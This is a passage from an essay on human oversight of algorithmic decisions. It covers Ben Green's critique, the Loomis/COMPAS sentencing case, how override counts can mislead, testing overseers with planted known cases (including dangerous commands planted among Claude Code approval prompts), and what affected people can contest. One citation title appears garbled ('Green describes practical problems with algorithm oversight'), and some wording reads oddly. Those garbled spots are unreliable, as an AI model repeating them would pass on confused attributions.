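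His second objection is that a government can use the promise of oversight to justify a system it would otherwise have to fix or abandon. The system's leaders and vendors take the credit when it works, but when it fails they can blame the employee who was supposed to catch the error. Austria's public employment service, for example, praised the precision of an algorithm that sorted job seekers, but called it a mere "second opinion" when people raised concerns.

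Green discusses *State of Wisconsin v. Loomis*, a 2016 case in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider COMPAS scores when deciding sentences. COMPAS is software that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again. The court required a list of concerns about the software to accompany the scores, and said that judges must use their own discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score.

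Green thinks this reasoning defeats itself. There is no point in using a score that may only support a sentence the judge would have chosen anyway, because a score can improve sentences only by changing some of them. The list of concerns doesn't solve the problem, because it is a disclaimer that applies equally to every score.

Defenders of oversight reply that it can work if overseers have time, their own evidence and a chance to learn from their mistakes. Green acknowledges that staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many errors made by an algorithm that helps them choose which reports of child neglect to investigate. The German radiologists read each scan before seeing any alert, then used the alerts to find cancers they had missed. By contrast, overseers of Gmail's spam protection have tight schedules and many cases to review, according to the Ford School's *Green describes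 practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025).

The number of overrides is a poor measure of whether oversight works. Suppose a system makes 50 errors in 1,000 cases. An overseer corrects 30 of them but also overturns 4% of the 950 correct decisions, which adds 38 errors. The 68 overrides might look diligent, but the number of errors has risen from 50 to 58. Some of the guidance Green reviewed could encourage this, because it warns that a decision may count as solely automated if people agree with the algorithm too often.

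A proper test has to measure both kinds of override. Supervisors can add cases with known answers to the ordinary queue, as airports do with stored images of weapons, and compare the results with how the system performs alone. Anthropic's vendor did part of this when it planted dangerous commands among Claude Code's approval prompts. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) examines how to test compliance with Article 14, which sets no minimum score for overseers.

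Green would accept oversight that passed such a test. He proposes that before using an algorithm, a government agency should have to justify its use in writing, provide evidence that the planned oversight works, and get public approval. Without that evidence, Green would keep the algorithm out of use, whereas Article 14 doesn't require anyone to show that overseers catch errors. His argument is strong against policies that merely add a person, but the radiologists' results are evidence against any claim that people never help.

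### What the affected person can contest

The design of a gate also determines whether the person it affects can object.

| Output | What the person sees | What they can challenge | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible block | A refusal | The refusal itself | The harm may come before the review |
| Score sent to someone else | Usually just the recipient's decision | The score and the data behind it | Finding out who produced it and how much it counted |
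| Warning label | The label, if it is shown to them | Whether the label is accurate | Showing that it changed what readers did |
| Silent reduction | A disappointing result | Nothing in particular | Not knowing that it happened |

A block is the easiest to contest, but Green points out that a right to human review puts the burden on people who have already been harmed, many of whom lack the knowledge or means to use it. The review may also come too late to help, for example when a patient needs an antibiotic today.

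European law now gives people more power over scores than SCHUFA wanted to allow, as long as a recipient draws strongly on them. Article 22 is harder to apply to a label. If a platform marks a small newspaper's accurate story as disputed, thousands of readers each decide whether to believe the story. The newspaper can ask the platform to remove the label, but it would struggle to prove that the label had affected it as significantly as a refused loan affects an applicant.

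People affected by a silent reduction don't know there is anything to contest. The GDPR requires organisations to tell people about automated decisions that significantly affect them, but a general notice doesn't identify the affected results. Anthropic's original policy for Fable 5 had the same weakness. Under such a policy, an auditor with access to the system's records would have to look for mistakes on users' behalf.
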